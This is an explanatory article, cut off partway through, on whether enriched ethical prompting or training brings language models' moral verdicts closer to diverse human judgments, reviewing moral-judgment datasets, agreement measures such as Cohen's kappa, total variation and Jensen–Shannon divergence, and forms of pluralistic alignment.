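# Whether richer ethical training improves language models' agreement with diverse moral judgments

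## The question and its background

People disagree about right and wrong, and large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, match some people's views better than others'. Researchers compare models' moral judgments (verdicts that an act is right, wrong, acceptable or unacceptable) with people's. They try to bring the two closer, usually by giving the model richer ethical training or instructions.

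The care of ageing parents shows how far people can differ on an ordinary question. In China in 2018, 98% of respondents to the World Values Survey (2023), a repeated international survey of moral, social and political attitudes, agreed that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents. Mongolians split: in the World Values Survey (2024) 60% agreed, 19% disagreed and 21% took neither side. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Commitment to Family in Increasingly Post-Christian Europe*, agreement within Europe runs from 93% in Georgia through 47% in Germany to 16% in the Netherlands. (Those figures are second-hand, from a map that a Twitter user drew from survey data.)

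Suppose a woman's widowed father can no longer live alone. She has a spare room, but taking him in would mean giving up her job, so she finds him a place in a care home. She asks a chatbot whether she did wrong. Researchers have tried three ways of enriching ethical training that could affect the chatbot's answer.

One is to tell the model to consider feelings and relationships before it decides. Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, gave models prompts that combine a list of basic human values with care ethics, an ethical theory centered on relationships, dependence and responsiveness to others' needs. Given such a prompt, the model would write about what the father needs, what his daughter owes him and how losing her job would affect them both, and then give its verdict.

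Another approach is to fit the model's ethical framework (the moral theory or system of values it reasons from) to the user's culture. *MET* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) gives models 37 "grounds", which include ethical theories, value systems and ways of handling conflict. The model picks the grounds that suit the case and reasons from them in the user's language. In one example, the same situation led to first-principles reasoning in English and to contractarianism (roughly, morality as a fair agreement) in Korean. Lee and colleagues read the Korean choice as a reflection of Confucian values, which is a little surprising because contractarianism is usually associated with Hobbes and Rawls. They also treat language as a proxy for culture, so Spanish speakers in Madrid and Lima would be assigned the same culture.

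The remaining approach is to train the model on many people's verdicts. For *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) collected 626,714 verdicts on 32,766 real anecdotes from an internet forum and trained small language models to predict how the forum's members would divide over each anecdote. Such a model would estimate what share of the forum would blame the daughter. Delphi, a better-known model trained on moral verdicts, followed in 2021.

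Training on verdicts teaches the model a particular group's answers, so better agreement with that group is not very surprising. Improved agreement with other people would be a more interesting result. Instructions about care or culture contain no answers, so they should raise agreement only when the model had left out of its answers something that the people who judged the case cared about, such as the daughter's exhaustion or the weight her family puts on filial duty.

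### How a model comes to give moral verdicts

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of research that applies psychological tests to models, write the process as

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = f(x_{<t}; \theta)$$

where $x_t$ is the next token, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, including the user's question, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The model has no separate component for ethics. "She did nothing wrong" comes out of the same procedure as a recipe.

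In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of books, articles and websites. Nobody labels this text as morally good or bad, but it includes moral judgments from advice columns, scripture, court reports and forum arguments. After this stage, a model will continue a moral question the way similar text tends to continue.

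Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically questions paired with the sort of answer the developer wants. Many developers then add reinforcement learning from human ratings, in which the model produces several answers, people rate or rank them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In practice, a second model is often trained to predict the ratings, and its predictions are used in place of new human ratings. Raters mostly consider whether an answer is helpful and safe, so much of a chatbot's moral outlook is probably a by-product of other aims. Ye and colleagues report that this kind of training narrows the range of values that models express, which would make human disagreement harder to reproduce.

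Prompting changes only $x_{<t}$, not $\theta$. An instruction to reason from care ethics takes little effort to try, but it lapses when the conversation ends and can draw only on what the model learned in training. Training changes $\theta$, so its effects appear in every later conversation, including those where they are unwanted. Some projects do both. Lee and colleagues first prompt a model to reason from its chosen grounds, then fine-tune it on the answers that reached the expected verdict.

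Models usually pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same model can therefore excuse the daughter in one run and condemn her in the next, so a single answer is weak evidence of how often it would do either. For this reason Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, put each dilemma to a model as many times as they had human verdicts on it, and compared how often the model and the people gave each verdict.

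### The psychology behind the hope

Most of the reasons for expecting enrichment to work come from research on people.

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that people sense intuitively and at once that an act is wrong, and that their reasoning mostly comes afterwards, to justify the verdict to others. If he is right, a person's rationale, the reason they state for a verdict, may have had little to do with how they reached it.

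Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, from the same year, gives reasoning a larger role. Greene proposed that two systems compete in moral judgment. He linked the fast, emotional system to people's reluctance to harm one person to save several, and the slow, deliberate system to weighing consequences.

Care ethics owes much to the psychologist Carol Gilligan. In the 1980s she criticised Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, then the leading account, for treating reasoning from abstract principles of justice as the highest stage. In her interviews, especially those with women, she heard a different approach that began from particular relationships and what the people in them needed from each other.

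Researchers often paste lists from two other theories into prompts. Moral Foundations Theory, which Haidt developed with colleagues, sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. Its proponents attribute moral disagreement to the different weights that people and cultures give these foundations. Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which covers more than morality, names ten values, including security, tradition, achievement and benevolence. It arranges them by how their motives conflict, with openness to change opposed to conservation and self-enhancement opposed to self-transcendence.

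Not all of this clearly favours enrichment. If people's reasons come after their verdicts, as Haidt argues, then prompting a model to write better reasons won't necessarily move its verdicts towards theirs. Training on the verdicts themselves seems closer to imitating intuition. Greene's theory gives emotion a substantial role in moral judgment, but an instruction to consider feelings adds words about emotion to the context, and it is an open question whether those words affect a model's judgments as emotion affects people's. Ye and colleagues use a model's "values" or "personality" to mean regular patterns in its output, and they make no claim about an inner state.

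The case for relationships has more direct support. In *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*, Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) asked 423 Americans how far relationships such as those between siblings, housemates or romantic partners should involve, for instance, care or reciprocity. In a second study, with 1,320 participants, those expectations predicted with high precision how wrong people would judge an act within a given relationship. A description of an act that omits the relationship therefore leaves out much of what drives people's judgments.

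Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, reached a compatible result by studying which dilemmas people bring up unprompted. They sorted 369,161 forum posts into 29 types. The most common, present in 44% of posts, was doing something that the other person in a relationship disapproves of. Several types, including failing to do what someone close expects, showed almost no correlation with any of the moral foundations. A prompt built on Moral Foundations Theory may therefore be of little help with the problems people raise most often.

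### Whether a model should match people

Researchers can count how often a model's verdicts match those of a stated group, but this descriptive measure cannot settle the normative question of whether the verdicts ought to match, and even high agreement does not make them correct. Lourie and colleagues make this distinction explicitly. They set out to predict a community's judgments and leave it to people to decide which norms a system should follow.

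How a model should handle disagreement between cultures depends partly on a philosophical dispute. *The Relativistic Car*, a paper on the ethics of self-driving vehicles, contrasts relativism with universalism. A relativist holds that an act is right for members of a culture whose dominant belief is that it is right, and wrong for members of a culture whose dominant belief is that it is wrong. A universalist holds that the act is right for both or wrong for both, whatever the cultures believe. If a model judged one daughter in Georgia and another in the Netherlands, and condemned one but excused the other for the same act, a relativist could say that it got both cases right. A universalist would say that it had misadvised one of the two women, unless their circumstances differed in some way that matters. Their circumstances may well differ. Christian Smith, a sociologist quoted by the Institute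 for Family Studies, attributes part of the variation across Europe to welfare states that reduce the need for care from children. Some of the apparent disagreement over values could therefore reflect practical differences, such as the quality of care homes.

Even people who aren't universalists can have reasons to be wary of majorities. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected 40 million decisions from an online game about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Players strongly preferred to spare the young over the old, and more weakly preferred to spare executives over homeless people. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers need not adopt such preferences, and they note that German guidelines from 2017 prohibit any distinction by age. Majority verdicts also leave out the minority. Among the Mongolians who took a side on the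 duty to parents, about 76% agreed, so the consensus level (the share holding the majority verdict) was 0.76. A model that always affirmed the duty would match the majority every time but contradict roughly one in four of these respondents.

A mismatch between models' moral judgments and people's still matters because people ask models for moral advice. Russo and colleagues start from the growth of this use, and they suggest that people want advice most in grey areas, since few need to be told that stealing candy from a toddler is wrong. Someone who distrusts a friend's verdict can ask a different friend, but a widely used model with a consistent tilt gives similarly tilted advice to everyone who consults it. Matching the spread of human opinion would not fully solve this. Russo and colleagues concede that most users see a single reply, so even a model whose verdicts divided exactly as people's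 do would show each user only one side. They suggest answers that present several moral perspectives together. In any case, someone can coherently want to know how large the gap is without wanting it closed.

### Where the human verdicts come from

The answer to the descriptive question depends on whose judgments the model is supposed to match, and the standard datasets draw on very different groups of people.

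ETHICS, a benchmark (a standard test set) that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, covers justice, duty, virtue, well-being and commonsense morality. Paid crowd workers wrote and labelled most of its scenarios, and the team discarded cases on which the labellers disagreed. A high score therefore shows that a model agrees with English-speaking crowd workers where they agree with one another, but it provides no evidence about cases like the daughter's.

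Social Chemistry, which Maxwell Forbes and colleagues published in the same year, takes many of its everyday situations from Reddit. Crowd workers wrote rules of thumb for each situation and estimated, without polling anyone, how many people would agree with them. *DailyDilemmas* (2024), a set of dilemmas that GPT-4 generated, used those estimates to find less clear-cut starting points, choosing actions with an anticipated agreement of 50% or 75–90%.

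The Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, the source of both *Scruples* and the data of Yudkin and colleagues, is useful because it records actual votes. A user describes something they did and asks whether they were in the wrong. Commenters reply with a code, usually "NTA" (not the asshole) or "YTA" (you're the asshole), and their reasons. The median story in *Scruples* drew only eight verdicts, a small sample for estimating how a community divides. Russo and colleagues built a newer set from posts of late 2024, with 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 verdicts, or about 32 each. Because models' pretraining data includes a great deal of Reddit, they might have memorised the outcomes, so the team had GPT-4o-mini rewrite every post and kept only the 7.2% that it never recognised as coming from the forum.

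The judges on r/AmITheAsshole are volunteers who hear one party's version of events. They are probably young, since 44% of Reddit's users are between 18 and 29. To check the forum against a broader group, Yudkin and colleagues collected dilemmas from a sample of 510 people that mirrored the US census, and had a separate group judge them. Across the 29 types, the rate of condemnation on Reddit correlated at 0.68 with that group's wrongness ratings. This is reassuring about broad patterns, at least for Americans, but it compares averages for whole types and doesn't show that the two groups would reach the same verdict on the same story. Reddit users would probably judge the daughter leniently, since failing to do what someone close expects drew the least condemnation of any type, with about 24% of verdicts going against the poster. Most people in China might disagree with a model that had learned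 from the forum to excuse her.

The Moral Machine reaches much further, with players in 233 countries and territories, but they too are self-selected, having come across an online game and chosen to play. Awad and colleagues found three broad clusters of countries, which they call Western, Eastern and Southern. They also found a correlation of 0.49 between how much a country's answers in the game differ from those of the United States and its cultural distance from the United States in the World Values Survey. They take such correlations as some support for the data despite the self-selection. However, the game covers only unavoidable car crashes, which are a small part of moral life.

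The World Values Survey has the most careful sampling of the five, since its national teams aim for representative samples of adults. The teams use a common questionnaire, but the survey was designed to track attitudes, and most of its questions are about general statements rather than particular cases. A Mongolian who agrees that children have a duty to care for their parents might still decide, after hearing about the job, the spare room and the care home, that this daughter did nothing wrong.

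## How agreement with human moral judgments is measured

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models and found that the evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments on curated scenarios. Researchers can define a match in several ways, and a model can score perfectly on one measure and poorly on another.

This example uses three things the daughter might have done about her father, with invented figures for how many people would accept each. Two hypothetical models judge each case many times.

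| Act | People who accept it | Model A accepts | Model B accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires a carer to visit him at home | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Moves him into a care home | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Moves him there without asking him first | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.55 |

### Majority agreement and Cohen's kappa

Majority agreement is the share of cases in which the model gives the verdict that most people gave:

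$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[v_i = m_i]$$

Here $n$ is the number of cases, $v_i$ is the model's usual verdict on case $i$, $m_i$ is the majority's verdict, and the bracket equals 1 if the verdicts match and 0 otherwise. Model A scores 100%. Model B scores 67%, because it slightly favors accepting the third act, which a slight majority of people reject. Most readers would probably still call B the better match. Majority agreement ignores how divided people are, so it doesn't penalize A for its certainty about the care home, to which four in ten people object.

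The measure is also kind to lenient models. On r/AmITheAsshole most verdicts clear the poster, so a model that excused everybody would look fairly good. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, discounts the agreement that two judges would reach by luck, given how often each of them accepts:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose people accept 80 acts out of 100, a model accepts 90, and they agree on 90. If both judged at random at those rates, they would both accept an act 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time and both condemn it 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of the time. So $p_e$ is 0.74, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.62.

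These numbers are possible only if the model accepted all 80 acts that people accepted and 10 of the 20 that they condemned. It therefore missed half of the acts that people thought were wrong, despite a raw agreement of 90%. A model that accepted every act would have a raw agreement of 80% and a kappa of zero.

Kappa depends heavily on the mix of cases. With raw agreement fixed at 0.90, kappa is 0.80 if people and the model each accept half the acts, but slightly below zero if each accepts 95% of them. Comparing kappas from two datasets is therefore risky. Like majority agreement, kappa also fails to reflect 60–40 splits when researchers first reduce the human verdicts on each case to a single answer.

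### Why a high correlation isn't enough

Many studies collect ratings instead of yes-or-no verdicts, and report Pearson's correlation between people's average ratings and the model's:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)(m_i - \bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i - \bar m)^2}}$$

where $h_i$ is now the average human rating of act $i$, $m_i$ is the model's rating, and the bars mark averages over all the acts. The result is near 1 if the model's ratings rise and fall with people's. Adding a constant to every one of the model's ratings leaves $r$ unchanged. If people rate the wrongness of three acts at 1, 3 and 5 on a seven-point scale and a model rates them at 3, 5 and 7, the correlation is a perfect 1.0, though every rating is two points too high. If anything above 4 counts as wrong, people condemn one of the acts and the model condemns two.

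The best-known result of this kind is from 2023, when Danica Dillion and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's and people's ratings of 464 moral scenarios. The scenarios came from earlier psychological studies and included good and bad acts, from mild (yelling at a server) to severe. The result encouraged the idea that models might stand in for human participants in research.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that the model was reacting to familiar wording. They changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, in 30 of the scenarios to give each a different meaning. For example, cutting off an elder's beard to shame him became cutting it off to shave him. Each of 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models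 rated both, including Centaur, a version of Llama-3.1 70B fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments.

| Rater | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
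| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

People's average rating of the scenario about the elder's beard rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed, from −3.90 to −3.82. People approved of campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners and disapproved of doing so for rightfully convicted ones, but GPT-4o-mini rated the two campaigns nearly the same, at 3.86 and 3.81.

The original correlations are less informative than they look. People's average scores for the 30 original scenarios fall into two clusters, with the good acts between 2.4 and 3.4 and the bad ones between −3.5 and −2.0. A rule that gave every good act one fixed score and every bad act another would correlate with those averages at 0.99. A model could therefore match the best of the four by telling good acts from bad ones, without judging how good or bad each act is.

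For the same reason, the fall after rewording probably exaggerates how much worse the models became. Rewording moved most of the human averages towards the middle of the scale, and a correlation tends to drop when there are fewer easy contrasts, even if the errors stay the same size. People may also have misread some of the stranger new items, since helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection still got an average rating of 1.76. But these problems don't easily explain the models' mistakes on the beard and prisoner items. All four models are old, and the experiment can't show whether a recent one would make the same mistakes.

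A second team, led by Matthew Grizzard, used the same scenarios but measured more than correlation. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), they compared the ratings that text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o gave to 60 situations with the average ratings from 940 people. The correlations were high, but in 52 of the 60 situations the models' ratings differed clearly from people's. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts too generously and bad ones too harshly. One model used only nine distinct scores and the other 16, whereas the human averages took 57 distinct values. Averaging explains some of this difference, since one person rating in whole numbers would also repeat scores. The models' exaggeration at both ends of the scale is more serious, and correlation doesn't measure it.

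Measured agreement also depends on the choice of experiments. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight published studies with Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1, GPT-4 and Llama 2 Chat 70b, and found that the models' alignment with people varied between experiments. A correlation from one set of scenarios is therefore weak evidence of how closely a model will agree with people on another set.

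### Comparing the spread of verdicts

To capture disagreement, researchers can compare the share of people who accept each act with the share of the model's runs that accept it. Russo and colleagues take the absolute difference for each dilemma and average it:

$$\bar\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|p_i - q_i\right|$$

where $p_i$ is the human share and $q_i$ is the model's. Model A's gaps on the three acts are 0.05, 0.40 and 0.45, so its mean gap is 0.30. Model B's gaps are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10, and its mean is about 0.07. The model with perfect majority agreement is more than four times as far from people as the other one.

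If a model always gives the majority verdict, its gap on each case equals the share of people in the minority, which is 1 minus the consensus level. Its mean gap is therefore above zero unless people are unanimous on every case.

The mean gap has no sign, so a model that is too lenient can get the same score as one that is too harsh. The gap can also be small when the model misrepresents every group. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a review of research on representing disagreement, gives an invented example with two groups of equal size. One group chooses an option 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the model reverses these rates. Overall, people and the model both choose the option half the time, so the gap is zero even though it is 0.6 within each group.

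Where a question has more than two answers, researchers need a distance between whole distributions. One is total variation:

$$TV(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y}\left|P(y) - Q(y)\right|$$

$P(y)$ is the share of people who give answer $y$, and $Q(y)$ is the model's share. With only two answers, total variation reduces to the gap above. On the duty to parents, 60% of Mongolians agreed, 21% took neither side and 19% disagreed. A model that agreed 60% of the time and otherwise took neither side would never disagree, yet its total variation would be only 0.19. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting separately whether a model ever gives the less common answers.

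Another distance is Jensen–Shannon divergence. It builds on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions:

$$KL(P\|Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

KL divergence becomes infinite if people sometimes give an answer that the model never gives. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with their midpoint, $M = \frac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

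$$JS = \frac{KL(P\|M) + KL(Q\|M)}{2}$$

Different measures give different values for the same mismatch, so a reader has to check which one each paper used before comparing their results. For the care home, where 60% of people and all of Model A's runs accept, total variation is 0.40. Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.24 with base-2 logarithms and 0.16 with natural logarithms. Some papers report its square root, which here is 0.49 (base 2).

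Total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence do not depend on the order of the answers. If the model had moved the 19% of Mongolians who disagreed into full agreement, total variation would still be 0.19. Wasserstein distance would double, because it multiplies each share by how far it has to move along the scale.

### Comparing reasons

Two judges can reach the same verdict for different reasons. To compare reasons, researchers usually have a model label each rationale with the values it mentions, and then calculate the overlap between two sets of labels. The Jaccard index divides the number of values in both sets by the number in either:

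$$J(V_1,V_2) = \frac{|V_1 \cap V_2|}{|V_1 \cup V_2|}$$

If a person excuses the daughter by citing autonomy, care and fairness, and a model cites autonomy, care and honesty, they share two of the four values cited, so the index is 0.5.

In practice, even two labellings of the same text are unlikely to have an agreement score near 1. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate 1,000 dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label each explanation the models gave with up to five of 48 values. When Gemini 2.5 Flash relabelled the same explanations under different random settings, the two sets of labels overlapped by 0.64 on average. Its overlap with a human judge, on 100 explanations, was 0.53. In rounds where two models reached the same verdict, the values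 in their explanations overlapped by roughly 0.4 to 0.5, which isn't far below the overlap between two labellings of the same text.

The Jaccard index also does not measure how much weight each value carried or which side it supported. "Family duty" might be used to defend the daughter, who visits every day, or to attack her.

The score also depends on what the model is asked to do. MoReBench is a set of moral dilemmas for which professional philosophers wrote lists of points that a good analysis should cover. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) report that open-ended answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 68–72% of those points on 100 cases. When they asked the models to write such lists themselves, coverage rose to 84–89%. They conclude that the lower figures were largely due to how researchers had framed the task.

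Writing lists may be too easy a test. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered 86% in its lists, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 54% in its open-ended answers. Coverage also doesn't penalize extra points. In a sample of 100 cases, Zhu and Lazar counted 2.26 times as many points found only in the models' lists as points found only in the philosophers'. The Jaccard index would count every extra point as disagreement, including the sensible ones.

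The reasons a model gives also depend on whether it gives them before or after deciding. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave a range of models 640 dilemmas about self-driving cars. Models that reasoned before deciding tended to appeal to duties and rules, whereas models that decided first and explained afterwards tended to appeal to outcomes. A study that compares people's reasons with a model's should therefore collect both before the decision or both after it. Most forum comments give a verdict and a justification together, so they don't show which the commenter reached first.

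### Three senses of pluralism

The right measure depends on what a model should do when people disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) separates three aims that researchers had tended to treat as one, called pluralism.

A model is Overton-pluralistic if its reply presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. Asked about the care home, such a model would set out the case that the daughter owed her father a place in her home, the case that she was entitled to keep her job, and any other view with serious support. Wu and Bodhwani propose two measures for this. If $O_H$ is the set of views that people support and $O_M$ is the set in the model's reply, then

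$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_H|}, \qquad \text{Validity} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_M|}$$

If people hold four views and the model lists five, three of which match, coverage is 0.75 (three of four) and validity is 0.60 (three of five). The two should be reported together because a model could raise its coverage by listing every view imaginable. The difficulty is deciding which views are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people and setting a minimum level of support, and they warn that choosing the set of reasonable views badly leads to false balance.

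A steerably pluralistic model faithfully adopts a perspective on request, such as a culture's, a political movement's or a moral theory's. For this, researchers need to know whether the request moved the model closer to the people it names. Wu and Bodhwani measure the gain as the amount by which the request shrinks the distance between the model's answers and the group's:

$$\text{Gain} = D(P, Q_{\text{default}}) - D(P, Q_{\text{steered}})$$

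where $D$ is a distance such as total variation, $P$ is how the group answers, $Q_{\text{default}}$ is how the model answers by default, and $Q_{\text{steered}}$ is how it answers when told to take the group's view. Imagine a model that affirms the duty to parents 30% of the time by default and 100% of the time when told to answer as a Mongolian. Since 60% of Mongolians affirm it, the distance (counting only whether an answer affirms the duty) has grown from 0.30 to 0.40 and the gain is −0.10. The model moved in the right direction, but it overshot and ended up with a stereotype.

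Finally, a distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a stated population does. Total variation, Jensen–Shannon divergence and the mean gap are all suitable measures of this. Matching a population is a natural aim for simulating a survey, but a less natural one for giving advice. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a distributionally pluralistic model would express harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and that nobody has settled whose distribution a general chatbot should match.

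Majority agreement suits a system that has to return a single verdict, such as a filter for abusive messages, but it doesn't suit any of the three.

The distinction matters for judging enrichment because each method has a different natural target. Fitting a framework to a culture is an attempt at steering, while training on a forum's votes is usually meant to match the forum's majority or the spread of its votes. A prompt to reason from care ethics is harder to classify. It might steer the model to exactly the verdict a care ethicist would reach and still take it further from what most people think.

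### People's agreement with one another

A model's score means little unless we know how well people would do on the same test. If a share $p$ of people accept an act, two people picked at random give the same verdict with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. For the three acts in the example, this probability is 0.905, 0.52 and 0.505, averaging 0.64. A model that always sided with the majority would agree with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, and no model that sees only the case could do better. So 70% agreement with individual people might be a poor result or the best possible one, depending on how much people agree with each other.

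The same goes for comparisons between groups. Reddit's rates of condemnation correlated at only 0.68 with those of Yudkin and colleagues' broader American sample, so a model that reproduced Reddit's rates exactly would also reach only 0.68, and the shortfall would be poor evidence of a fault in the model.

Small samples can produce a gap even when a model has the same odds of each verdict as people do. If people were evenly split and a model gave each verdict half the time, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.10 with 32 human verdicts and 32 model runs per dilemma, roughly the numbers in Russo and colleagues' dataset. With eight verdicts, the median in *Scruples*, it would be about 0.20. The lowest average gap that Russo and colleagues report without the prompting method they designed to close it is 0.22. Chance can't account for all of that, but it could account for a difference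 of 0.01 or 0.02 between models. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to carry this uncertainty through to their results, especially for small subgroups.

One way to respect human disagreement is to make "people are divided" a possible right answer. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) took 62 moral dilemmas from psychology papers, collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each, and classed a dilemma as ambiguous if between 40% and 60% of people said yes. Nearly half of them (29) were ambiguous. Models had to class each dilemma as yes, no or ambiguous, and GPT-4, the best one tested, was right 42% of the time. This need not contradict the correlation of 0.95 that Dillion and colleagues reported the same year, because they mixed plainly good acts with plainly bad ones, whereas *MoCa* used dilemmas that psychologists had designed to be hard.

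Nie and colleagues also scored every model on several measures, and the rankings depended on the measure. GPT-3.5-davinci-v3 was better than the small open model Alpaca-7B at separating clear yeses from clear noes, with an area under the curve of 0.61 against 0.45 (0.5 is chance). But Alpaca-7B picked the right class more often, 32% of the time against 20%, and had a smaller mean absolute error, 0.32 against 0.51. Either model could therefore be presented as closer to people, depending on which measure was reported. Nie and colleagues also found that models weigh features of a dilemma, such as whether the harm is a means or a side effect, quite differently from people, which no overall score would reveal.

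### How the question affects the score

Researchers can measure a model's view by sampling many answers, reading the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no", or asking it to estimate what percentage of people would say yes. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating these methods as interchangeable. For example, Model A, which always accepts the care home, might still correctly estimate that 40% of people object.

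Small changes in wording can greatly affect a model's moral judgments, at least in older models. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports an experiment in which an early version of ChatGPT argued both for and against sacrificing one life to save five, depending on how the question was phrased. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports a study in which language models answered "no" more often than "yes" even when the situation was logically identical. Such a model will look strict when asked whether an act is acceptable and lenient when asked whether it is wrong.

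In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) found that Google's PaLM, a model from 2022, answered differently when asked how important religion was than when asked how *un*important it was. Her World Values Benchmark partly corrects for this sensitivity to wording by putting each survey question to a model in several paraphrases and averaging the resulting probabilities. It then compares the averages with each country's answers using KL divergence.

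Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) ran the most thorough test of survey-style measurement in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They varied only the format, listing the options in ascending or descending order and asking for either an option's number or its full text. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, so reversing the order of the options could change which country a model appeared to agree with.

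Forcing a choice had an even larger effect. Earlier researchers had made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries, and concluded that it valued some nationalities more than others. When Khan and colleagues offered five options, including "no preference", GPT-4o chose "no preference" every time. When they removed that option, its answers produced a ranking of countries. Neither format is clearly right, since people often have to choose, and a model that always abstains could still be biased. But a comparison with people is fair only if the people and the model had the same options, and many studies don't ensure this. Samway and colleagues, for example, repeated a dilemma up to ten times if a model refused or answered in the wrong format.

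Order matters between models too. In the debates that Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran, GPT-4.1 almost never changed its mind when it and its opponent answered simultaneously, revising its first verdict in 0.6–3.1% of cases. When the models spoke in turn, it conformed strongly to the verdicts it had already seen. A study of either kind alone would have called it stubborn or pliable. (Some developers now train models to give the same verdict when the order of the material changes.)

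Khan and colleagues then told the models to answer as people from particular countries. The average distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries' answers. Prompts that they optimised on half of the human data reduced this to 1.94 times, which shows how much the result depends on the prompt. Some of the gap is probably an artefact of averaging, because national averages lie much closer together than individual people do, and a model that picks one option per question behaves more like an individual. Khan and colleagues say that their results don't make such tests fundamentally invalid, and they recommend that researchers choose their methods in advance and try to break their own findings.

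*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that prompting a model in a country's own language typically brings it closer to that country's values, with exceptions. Translation can also change what a question means, so a measured difference between two countries may partly reflect differences in the wording of the questions. Language affects people's answers too, and Barabadi et al. (2025) note that little research has compared models with people who answer in a second language.

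The same evaluation of cultural values showed that measuring only the distance to a country's true scores can be misleading. The models' answers for all countries clustered near the middle of nearly every scale, so a country whose people hold middling values will seem well represented, even though the model would have given much the same answers for any other country. The paper therefore also considers how far a model's answers for a country depart from the model's global average.

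Khan and colleagues had models rate pairs of job application letters that expressed opposite cultural values, with and without an instruction to reason first. The instruction alone shifted the ratings significantly on three of the six cultural dimensions. Enriched prompts about care ethics or Confucian values usually ask for reasoning too, so a fair test compares them with a plain prompt that also asks for reasoning. Otherwise, a researcher could attribute a change to the ethical content when any instruction to reason first would have produced it.

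## How existing models compare with people

Richer ethical training can improve agreement only if models disagree with people. The better models mostly agree with people on clear cases. They disagree more on cases that divide people, where a model tends to give the same verdict every time. Models also differ from people in the reasons they state, and how well they match people's judgments differs outside the English-speaking world. Most of the models in these comparisons date from 2022 to 2025, and the newest large commercial model is ChatGPT 5.2, from the end of 2025.

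### Everyday dilemmas

Russo and colleagues built the Moral Dilemma Dataset, a set of rewritten Reddit posts that provides the most direct measure of the gap. They began with 22,451 posts and 684,360 direct replies. They kept only the replies that said "NTA" or "YTA" (98.6% of the total) and the 1,618 posts that GPT-4o-mini no longer recognised once rewritten.

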